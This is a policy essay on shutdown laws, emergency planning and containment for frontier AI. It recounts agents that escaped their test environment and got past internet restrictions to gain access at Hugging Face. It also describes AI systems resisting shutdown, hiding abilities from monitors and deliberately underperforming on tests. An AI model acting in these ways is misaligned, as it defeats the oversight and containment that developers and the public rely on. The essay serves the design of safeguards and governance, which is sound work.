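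Before issuing an emergency order, the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary could then require the developer to take proportionate action, from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The developer would act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its records, and warn users where it could. Officials would then check that it had complied. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would not have its own kill switch or direct access to the developer's servers.

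Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from monitoring.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario", which is a much weaker use of the term than the *International AI Safety Report*'s.

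All four exclude "structured testing", but it is not certain that this would exclude an event like the one at Hugging Face, which supporters used to argue for the bill. Tom's Hardware concludes from the exclusion that the bill would not appear to cover such an event. However, the draft defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left. It does not define "other structured testing", so lawyers could still be arguing during the emergency about whether the test had ended when the agents got out.

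The secretary can also use this power only after finding that an incident "has occurred". The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced the same month, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Acting on an imminent risk could prevent the harm, but it requires officials to judge something that has not happened yet.

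#### The Emergency Button and Stop Rogue AI bills

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, wants companies to decide when to use an AI kill switch. In September he asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, which blocked this faster route but did not defeat the bill. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended requirement would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for analysing prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

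Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a new power, and a company can act faster than a cabinet secretary. But it relies on the company to shut down its own product, possibly at great expense and before the evidence is clear.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, sponsored by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, deals with the earlier problem of finding an agent so that it can be stopped. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first described the bill on 3 September. According to WLRN, the bill's standards would help organisations track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from Gottheimer's office, presents the bill as introduced, but WLRN still listed it on 16 September among bills that had not been introduced.

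#### Britain and China

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers a broad power to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for instance by disrupting money, food, energy or communications. The need must be urgent and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations lapse after at most 30 days, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within a week of receiving them.

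Ministers could in principle use this power to close a British data centre, but they would need to know which one to close, and the power does not bind a developer in California. They did not use it even during Covid-19. The act requires bodies such as the emergency services, councils and utilities to plan for emergencies, but it does not require AI developers to prepare alongside them. Gruetzemacher also cites work by Shaffer Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone (2026) at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on gaps in how the British government handles loss of control.

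China has added AI to the system it uses for other disasters. Zhang and colleagues explain that since the early 2000s a single framework has assigned responsibilities and helped officials mobilise resources quickly. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines cover every stage from preparation to recovery, which none of the three American bills does. However, Zhang and colleagues find that most existing Chinese measures address content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes, and that much technical work remains. Without that work, officials could have clear authority to act but not know what to order a data centre to do.

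#### Across borders

No national arrangement is enough for an AI system that runs in several countries. Gruetzemacher lists simultaneous shutdowns and agreed ways of separating networks among his measures, but says one of the main limitations of his framework is that it doesn't discuss international coordination. Without cooperation, he notes, a government could contain such a system only by violating other countries' sovereignty. Even a domestic order can affect other countries, because when a developer withdraws its model, foreign hospitals that use it lose access too, and their governments had no say. Governments could at least agree beforehand whom to call, what evidence to share and how much warning to give before a shutdown that affects another country.

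### The case for advance powers and the case for limits

Supporters of advance authorisation argue that a crisis is the wrong time to find out whether a company can shut down its model or whether the government may order it to. One supporter, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, praises the sponsors for "confronting this before a crisis forces the question". The improvised use of export law in June supports this argument. So does the July incident, in which OpenAI took more than five hours after an alert to begin stopping its tests, even without lawyers from two government departments involved.

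Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use such a power in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could act immediately against a cyber intrusion and thinks misuse is more likely. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better.

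Thierer is probably right about speed. Three senior officials are unlikely to consult, decide and issue an order within the 13 hours that OpenAI's agents needed to gain broad access at Hugging Face. An order would be more useful in a dispute that lasts for days, for example if a company refused to withdraw a profitable model. The most valuable part of the bill may therefore be the duty to maintain a working shutdown ability, because the company's own staff can use it long before the secretary finishes consulting. Thierer's worry about minimum standards is harder to assess, but the bill's minimum has to be compared with having no federal minimum at all.

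*Reason* also describes concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident. The date on Lieu's draft, 13 July, is evidence against this, because it is eight days before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the break-in.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for objective triggers, a narrow scope and expiry dates. The Kill Switch Act meets these conditions only in part. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage are fairly objective triggers, but officials could argue at length about whether a model concealed an "intention". The thresholds for computing power and revenue limit the bill to a few large companies, but it covers a broad range of conduct. An agent that disobeyed an instruction in any "high-stakes context" could qualify, however small the damage.

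The draft sets no expiry date for orders. A company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request is denied if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. A government that wanted to punish a company it disliked could keep that company's main product offline for some time before a judge ruled on the order.

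An expiry date would prevent a containment order from lasting indefinitely, but it conflicts with Gruetzemacher's advice to keep containment in place until the threat is gone. If an order ended automatically after 30 days, responders might have to reconnect a system they had not finished examining, and an adversarial system might only need to wait. A better rule would make the order expire unless officials renew it with fresh evidence and the approval of a judge or another independent person. The government would then have to prove that each extension was needed, and officials could replace a full shutdown with a narrower hold on one model while the investigation continued.

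Objective triggers, such as death tolls and damage estimates, are hard to manipulate but, like other effect triggers, come late. A law could allow a pause of a few hours on weaker evidence and require objective proof for anything longer. A company would then lose little if officials were wrong to order the short pause.

### How a shutdown law goes out of date

Emergency laws can last much longer than the technology they were written for. The US Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close facilities for "wire communication" when there is a state or threat of war. An escaped AI agent may not create that condition, and lawyers still disagree about how far the power extends to the internet.

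A shutdown law written around the AI models of 2026 could soon become outdated. Whether a model meets the $100 million threshold in the Kill Switch Act depends on the market price of cloud computing. Suppose a model took $120 million worth of computing power to develop and prices then fall by a quarter. The same computing power would cost $90 million, so on one reading the law would no longer cover the model, although it is as dangerous as before. Developers also keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computing power, so new models could be equally capable and stay below the threshold.

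The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue from the model, so a new company could release the most capable model in the world in January and remain outside the law until the following year. The draft is unclear about whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. A company qualifies by offering a model to others, but the duty might then extend to its other large models. This matters because an unreleased model ran most of the agents in the July incident.

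A capped fine deters a developer less as its revenue grows. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, which is about 15 times the daily revenue of a developer that earns $500 million a year from its model. For a developer that earns $50 billion a year, the same fine is about 15% of daily revenue, and the developer might choose to pay it rather than switch the model off.

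Lieu's draft addresses part of the problem by requiring the secretary to update every year which companies and systems the law covers. Annual updates are frequent for a regulation but slow compared with the growth in AI capabilities. Only Congress could change the definition of a covered incident, so if the exception for structured testing proved to be a mistake, officials would have to wait for a new law to correct it.

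Broader wording would last longer but give officials more room to misuse the power. Rand Paul's complaint about prescription software shows how quickly people object to a general term such as "advanced AI". An expiry date for the law, separate from the expiry of individual orders, would give Congress a deadline for revisiting the definitions, but Congress may miss it. Congress did not renew the law that protects American companies when they share information about cyber threats before it expired on 30 September 2025, and the law stayed lapsed for about six weeks.

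## Keeping a plan usable through rapid change

The invented laboratory reviews its plan once a year, but growing AI capability threatens all four planning assumptions well before the next review. Its staff could rewrite the whole plan every month, but they would probably soon stop doing it carefully. Military and water planners have developed ways to find the few parts of a plan that need watching and decide in advance what will replace them.

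### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan 25 to 30 years ahead while the Cold War was ending. Extrapolating from current trends no longer produced a believable future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from an existing plan and ask what must be true for it to work. Their method has five steps:

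1. Identify the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plan significantly were it false.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could make false within the planning period.
3. Define signposts, which are observable events showing that an assumption is weakening or has failed.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true.
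5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the last two steps with the example of a dinner date. Someone with an unreliable car can have it repaired (a shaping action) or arrange to borrow a neighbour's (a hedging action).

The first step is hard because planners rarely write down what they take for granted. Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders, who may notice an obvious omission. In late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume a continuing economic boom. This surprised the head of planning, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

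For the second step, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before they had to work out the Army's new role. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. An AI laboratory could run the same exercise with a gap of six months.

A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues consider a single United Nations peacekeeping mission weak evidence that the UN has replaced the United States as the world's policeman, because the mission could be an exception. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is also a poor signpost, because a model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform. An agent getting through a barrier is a better signpost, because it clearly shows that the barrier has failed.

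Some signposts appear too late to be useful. Dewar and colleagues cite the anti-tank weapons that surprised armies in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, and conclude that planners who may get no warning should hedge immediately. This applies to AI too, because planners may first learn that a model can defeat a barrier when it does so.

Nobody has shown that the method leads to better outcomes. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that showing this would require a competing plan for comparison, and they judge the method by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because planners can find a method useful even if it doesn't improve outcomes. But a laboratory can list its assumptions in an afternoon, so it doesn't need much evidence to justify trying the method.

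### Deciding in advance when to switch

Assumption-based planning shows which parts of a plan to watch, but not when to start building a replacement. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines it with a method for scheduling replacements. Planners first define success and list the measures that could achieve it. They then estimate, under many possible futures, when each measure will stop meeting the objectives, which is its "sell-by date". Next they arrange the measures into pathways, where a new measure replaces the previous one when it is no longer adequate. Finally they choose a few preferred pathways, decide what to do now, and set the signpost values at which they will act later.

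Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the water supply of the lower Rhine delta in the Netherlands. They estimated that existing arrangements would suffice for about 30 years and that improvements could add about ten. They also found that some choices rule out others. If the Dutch use large pumps to keep a lake at its present level, they cannot also raise the level to store more water. Similarly, if an AI developer lets its engineers lose the ability to investigate without AI, it may then be unable to shut its models down.

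A replacement also takes time to build:

**latest date to start the next measure = sell-by date of the current one − time needed to introduce the next**

The hypothetical laboratory's 25-minute response will be too slow once agents can do serious damage in that time. Suppose agents needed 60 minutes in March 2026. If that time halves every four months, it will reach 25 minutes in August 2026. If it halves every eight months, it will do so in January 2027. The laboratory's next measure, software that pauses a run at the first alarm, takes two months to build, so work has to start by June in the faster case and by November in the slower one. Waiting for the annual review in March 2027 would be too late in either case.

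Haasnoot and colleagues need such dates to be only roughly right, and they assumed steady change for their Dutch estimates. AI capability grows less evenly, so the laboratory should rely on measurements instead of a calendar. At the faster rate, the time until serious damage falls from 35 to 25 minutes in about two months. The laboratory should therefore start building the software when a test shows that this time has fallen to 35 minutes.

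But one new model could cut the time from 42 minutes to 12. The plan would then be out of date on the same day the laboratory got the signal to start building a replacement, so the laboratory also needs a stopgap that staff can use immediately.

### Reviews, expiry dates and replaceable instructions

*Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022), a RAND guide for organisations that run critical services, describes how to make and maintain a response plan. Planners gather information about threats, set objectives, develop possible responses, draft the plan and evaluate what could make it fail. Once leaders approve it, the organisation distributes it, trains and exercises with it, records the lessons and updates it. Repeating the whole cycle to change one number would be too slow, so staff should be able to correct a single part and test only what depends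 on it.

Certain events should prompt a review of the plan even when none is scheduled. For an AI developer, these include a new model, a major update to an existing one, a new tool for agents, a failed drill and an incident at another company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is an example of a response to such events. In August the company gave two reasons for urgently strengthening its monitoring and containment: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical cybersecurity rating.

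A plan still needs a maximum review interval because staff may not recognise an event that should prompt a review. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework used both event triggers and a time limit. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power, or after six months of improvements to a trained model.

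Individual parts of a plan can also have expiry dates, but the plan must specify what happens if nobody renews them. If the rule about checking alarms simply lapsed, the engineers would have no rule to follow. It is safer to stop the activity the rule covers, in this case overnight testing, until someone renews the rule.

Frequent changes are easier if the laboratory keeps the lasting parts of the plan separate from the technical instructions. One page can name the decision-makers, their deputies and the outside contacts. Time limits, alarm settings and disconnection commands can go on separate cards, which the head of security can replace the same day. In OpenAI's rule for unresolved alarms, for example, the duty to pause when in doubt could remain useful for years, while the 30-minute limit may need changing after the next model.

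### The invented laboratory's register

The laboratory can combine these methods in a register of its planning assumptions. The register starts with the four assumptions in the one-page plan. An outsider who reads the plan finds three more that nobody had written down: the engineers can keep up with the alarms, disconnecting the test environment stops the agents, and people answer their phones.

| Planning assumption in March 2026 | Signpost | Owner | Fallback | Expires after |
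|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring sees every connection | A planted connection raises no alarm | Head of monitoring | Stop all tests | 30 days |
| 2. Agents cannot alter logs or read responders' messages | An agent obtains a password for either system in a test | Head of security | Use separate telephones and the protected copy of the logs | A new model, or 90 days |
| 3. Agents need at least an hour to do serious damage | An agent does it faster on a sealed copy of the network | Head of testing | Test only while engineers watch and can pause a run at once | A new model, or 60 days |
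| 4. Engineers can investigate without the models they are shutting down | They cannot trace a practice incident within a day | Head of engineering | Use an open-weight model tested beforehand | A new model, or 90 days |
| 5. Two engineers can check every alarm | An alarm waits more than 15 minutes | Duty manager | Pause every run with a waiting alarm | 30 days |
| 6. Disconnecting the test environment stops the agents | A search finds a copy or account elsewhere | Head of security | Shut down all research computers | A new model, or 90 days |
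| 7. Named people or their deputies answer within ten minutes | Nobody answers a practice call | Chief executive's office | Call the next person on the printed list | 180 days |

In May, agents on the sealed network need 42 minutes to do serious damage. That is less than the hour in assumption 3, so the assumption's owner changes the number. The procedure still works because the engineers need only 25 minutes.

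In July the laboratory finishes training a much more capable model. Four assumptions expire with it, and the owners test all seven.

| Assumption | Result before July | Result with the new model | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Planted connection detected | Same | None |
| 2. Logs and messages | Agents obtain no password | An agent obtains one for the messaging system | Responders use separate telephones from the start |
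| 3. Time until serious damage | 42 minutes | 12 minutes | Software pauses the run, and engineers then decide whether it may restart |
| 4. Investigation without AI | 6 hours | 9 days | The open-weight model becomes the first tool |
| 5. Alarms per eight-hour night | 4 | 40 | More engineers or fewer simultaneous runs |
| 6. Disconnection | Agents stop | Same | None |
| 7. Telephones | Answered | Same | None |

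Assumption 3 is the most urgent, because a 25-minute response is now 13 minutes too slow. The pausing software will take two months to build, so until then the fallback allows tests only while engineers are watching. Assumption 5 fails because 40 alarms at 15 minutes each take ten hours, which is longer than the night shift.

The rest of the original page stays the same, including who may order each step. Under a fixed plan, the engineers would have kept using the 15-minute check until March 2027.

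The register works only if its tests are realistic and its owners report bad results. Testing for eight hours a day instead of 24 could triple the time a test takes, so the head of testing has a reason to dismiss the 12-minute result as a fluke. Someone else should run the measurement. The register will also omit any assumption that neither the staff nor the outsider has noticed.

### Limiting what agents can reach and do

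Six of the seven assumptions depend on what agents can do or how many alarms they cause. A laboratory can rely less on such assumptions by restricting agents' circumstances. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose this approach because it avoids the dispute over which capabilities could cause loss of control. They would limit three things:

- Deployment context: where people use an AI system and for what purpose. A model that transcribes old military documents is less dangerous than the same model in a targeting system.
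- Affordances: the resources and opportunities available to the system, such as internet access or the ability to run code.
- Permissions: what the system may do with them. An agent might be able to read a social media site but not post there.

For each affordance, planners ask whether the task requires it and what harm it could enable, then grant the fewest permissions the task needs. Stix and colleagues class critical infrastructure, military use and AI research as high-stakes contexts, and they would rule out direct control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits. They recommend reassessing the limits at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

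In the invented laboratory, an agent that tests software does not need email or the ability to open cloud accounts. Removing both is a shaping action in Dewar's sense, because it makes assumptions 3 and 6 more likely to stay true. If the next model cannot send email, planners do not have to predict how persuasive its emails would be.

Stix and colleagues expect the approach to fail in two ways over time. First, limits make AI systems less useful, so companies and governments will be tempted to loosen them as the systems improve. Developers already give agents wide access in AI research despite the high stakes, which shows how strong this temptation is. Second, future systems may persuade people to grant more access, or may get around the limits on their own.

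The second failure can happen without persuasion, as in July, when OpenAI's agents got past the software that was meant to keep them off the internet. A software limit still depends on a forecast of capability, though a narrower one. It is also hard to foresee everything an affordance allows. Ten tools can form more than 1,000 combinations, and a tool that runs code has no fixed list of uses.

Stix and colleagues therefore do not treat these limits as a permanent solution. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough access and ability to cause loss of control if something goes wrong. The measures they recommend for that stage include emergency response plans that are easy to carry out.

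### Discussion exercises and unannounced drills

Evidence for the benefits of emergency exercises is limited. A 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues found that participants in health emergency exercises generally knew more and felt more confident afterwards, but few of the studies measured how participants performed in a later emergency.

An exercise also achieves little if nobody acts on the result. In 2016 a counter-terrorism exercise in Greater Manchester showed that one police officer would have too many tasks in an attack and might fail to keep the other emergency services informed. This happened after the Manchester Arena bombing a year later. The public inquiry found that the police had known about the problem but not solved it.

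Unannounced drills can find failures that a discussion would miss. In 2015 and 2016, New York City's health department sent people pretending to have symptoms of measles or MERS into 49 hospital emergency departments without warning the staff on duty. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of the 95 drills, though nearly every hospital would probably have said in a discussion that its staff would do so.

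For an AI laboratory, such a drill tests whether the alarm wakes the engineer, whether the disconnection command works and whether the engineer is willing to use it. Discussions are better for decisions that nobody can safely practise, such as switching off a service that hospitals use. They can also reveal that two executives each believe they are in charge.

A few supervisors should know about each drill so they can stop it if a real incident begins. They should choose the time at random, including nights and weekends, and not tell the engineers it is a drill until containment is complete. Otherwise, staff may learn to ask whether an alarm is real before acting. Timing detection, decision and action separately shows which needs work.

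One successful drill is only weak evidence that a team can carry out the plan. Even a team that fails a quarter of its drills on average has about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row. The results also become less relevant when a new model arrives, so the laboratory should repeat the drill with that model.

Little is publicly known about AI companies' own exercises. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies planning for a political revolt after a catastrophe, which they expect to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Their planning focuses on educating members of Congress, because they want to shape the laws that would follow. OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and Anthropic declined to comment.

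Preparing for the political aftermath is sensible because a badly designed emergency law could last for years, but this preparation does nothing to stop an agent. The companies may also run technical drills that reporters did not hear about, but OpenAI's description fits a discussion better than an unannounced test. A developer could publish how often it holds drills and how long containment takes without revealing how its defences work.

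The scenarios are also disputed. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Greg Notch, an executive at the security company Expel, called Amodei's warning of an agent swarm taking over the internet "far-fetched". A drill based on a smaller incident, such as one agent leaving a test environment, would be useful whether or not Notch is right.

### Who may rewrite the rules

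If the head of testing can restore the one-hour assumption just because the fallback is inconvenient, the register does not bind anyone. But a rule that nobody can change is no better, because it will soon be wrong. AI developers' safety frameworks provide the best public record of how these companies change their rules, although the frameworks are not emergency plans.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and includes a log of the changes. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and gave its reasons in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table shows the changes most relevant to commitment.

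| Framework | What changed | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three, without tests fixed in advance | Frequent deadlines led to rushed work, and the best tests kept changing |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The security standard then coming into use no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so this hardly affected the risk |
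| Anthropic, February 2026 | Recommendations for the whole industry replaced some promises that Anthropic had made regardless of its rivals | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful set the pace |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may release high-risk models with safeguards and may adjust its rules after a rival's release; it no longer tracks persuasion as a category | A sharper focus on the most severe risks |

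Some of these changes corrected mistakes. Anthropic (2026) admits that it once missed the three-month deadline for its tests by three days because its staff wanted to do them better, and a rule that favors testing on time over testing well is a bad one. Other changes are harder to judge from outside. The May 2025 revision narrowed a standard eight days before Anthropic first released a model under it. Anthropic's argument about insiders may be right, but the timing gives critics a reason to doubt it.

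The largest change concerns pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now promises a delay when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained catastrophic risk. In a close race with one careless competitor, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Restraint would be hardest and a binding promise most valuable in that situation, which Anthropic says had not yet arisen when it changed the rule.

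Definitions can also decide whether a rule applies. In April and again in July 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI that doubles the overall rate of AI progress. The threshold now excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down equally. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which is close to the threshold, although the two may not measure the same thing. The threshold's wording could therefore determine whether stronger safeguards are required.

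Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Under its revised Preparedness Framework, it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The conditions include a public announcement and a check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objects that the framework does not say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

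OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing, since the old framework's highest level described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to persuasion, as well as loss of control and incident response. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires companies to address manipulation, so an outside rule brought back much of what OpenAI had removed.

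Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. The September revision added harmful manipulation to the risks covered and expanded the discussion of models that might resist shutdown, so revisions can also make a framework stricter. Stix and colleagues quote the framework's threshold for AI research, which applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" substantially beyond historical rates. This is an effect trigger, because it cannot be met until the acceleration has begun.

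Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy, and it consults a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not learn of a weaker rule until it applies. It also plans a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves old safety goals with their original deadlines. For example, in February Anthropic set a goal for testing its safeguards, with a deadline of January 2027, and met it in October. Such records make it harder for Anthropic to weaken a commitment unnoticed, though it could still do so openly.

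An emergency plan can reduce the conflict by making rules easier to tighten than to weaken. In the invented laboratory, the person responsible for an assumption could tighten a rule immediately. Weakening one would take 30 days, a written reason and the agreement of someone who does not profit from faster testing. During an incident, nobody could weaken a rule except through a recorded exemption that ends after 24 hours. Responders need that exemption because a strict rule can obstruct them, as Hugging Face found when safety restrictions blocked its analysis. These arrangements would still depend on the chief executive's willingness to follow them, unless a regulator or contract enforced them.

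### Slowing capability growth

Developers could also give planners more time by slowing AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause but proposes legislation requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on future models. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models against theft. Amodei called such delays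 costly and announced them less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

A simple example compares slower progress with faster revision. Suppose a new model appears every 120 days and makes part of a plan out of date, and staff need 40 days to replace that part. Suppose also that a 75-day wait delays each new model by the full 75 days.

| Approach | Days between models | Days to update the plan | Share of time out of date |
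|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 40 | 33% |
| Faster revision | 120 | 10 | 8% |
| A 75-day wait | 195 | 40 | 21% |
| Both | 195 | 10 | 5% |

Faster revision helps more in this example, but some updates cannot be rushed. If a new containment system takes 150 days to build and models arrive every 120 days, the next model will always arrive before the system is finished. With 195 days between models, the system would work for the last 45 days of each cycle.

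The real benefit of a wait would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. The wait also restricts only one use of the new model. Agents running on it could still do other work, so an emergency plan might be out of date from the first day. A better rule for emergency planning would also require the developer to hold a successful drill with the new model before giving its agents wide access.

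One objection is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone benefits if everyone slows down but each company is afraid to go first. The same applies to countries, particularly the United States and China. A law binding all American developers would remove the problem among those developers but not between countries. Open-weight models would also keep improving during a slowdown, at least for a while.

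Critics also distrust the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. When several AI leaders called for a slowdown in September, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

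Others think the proposal is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts Amodei's premise that good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that its participation encourages others to race. If he is right, an extra two or three months per model would not make advanced AI safe, although responders could still use the time to repair their plans. Anthropic's current 14 days would cover the ten-day update in the example but not the 40-day one.
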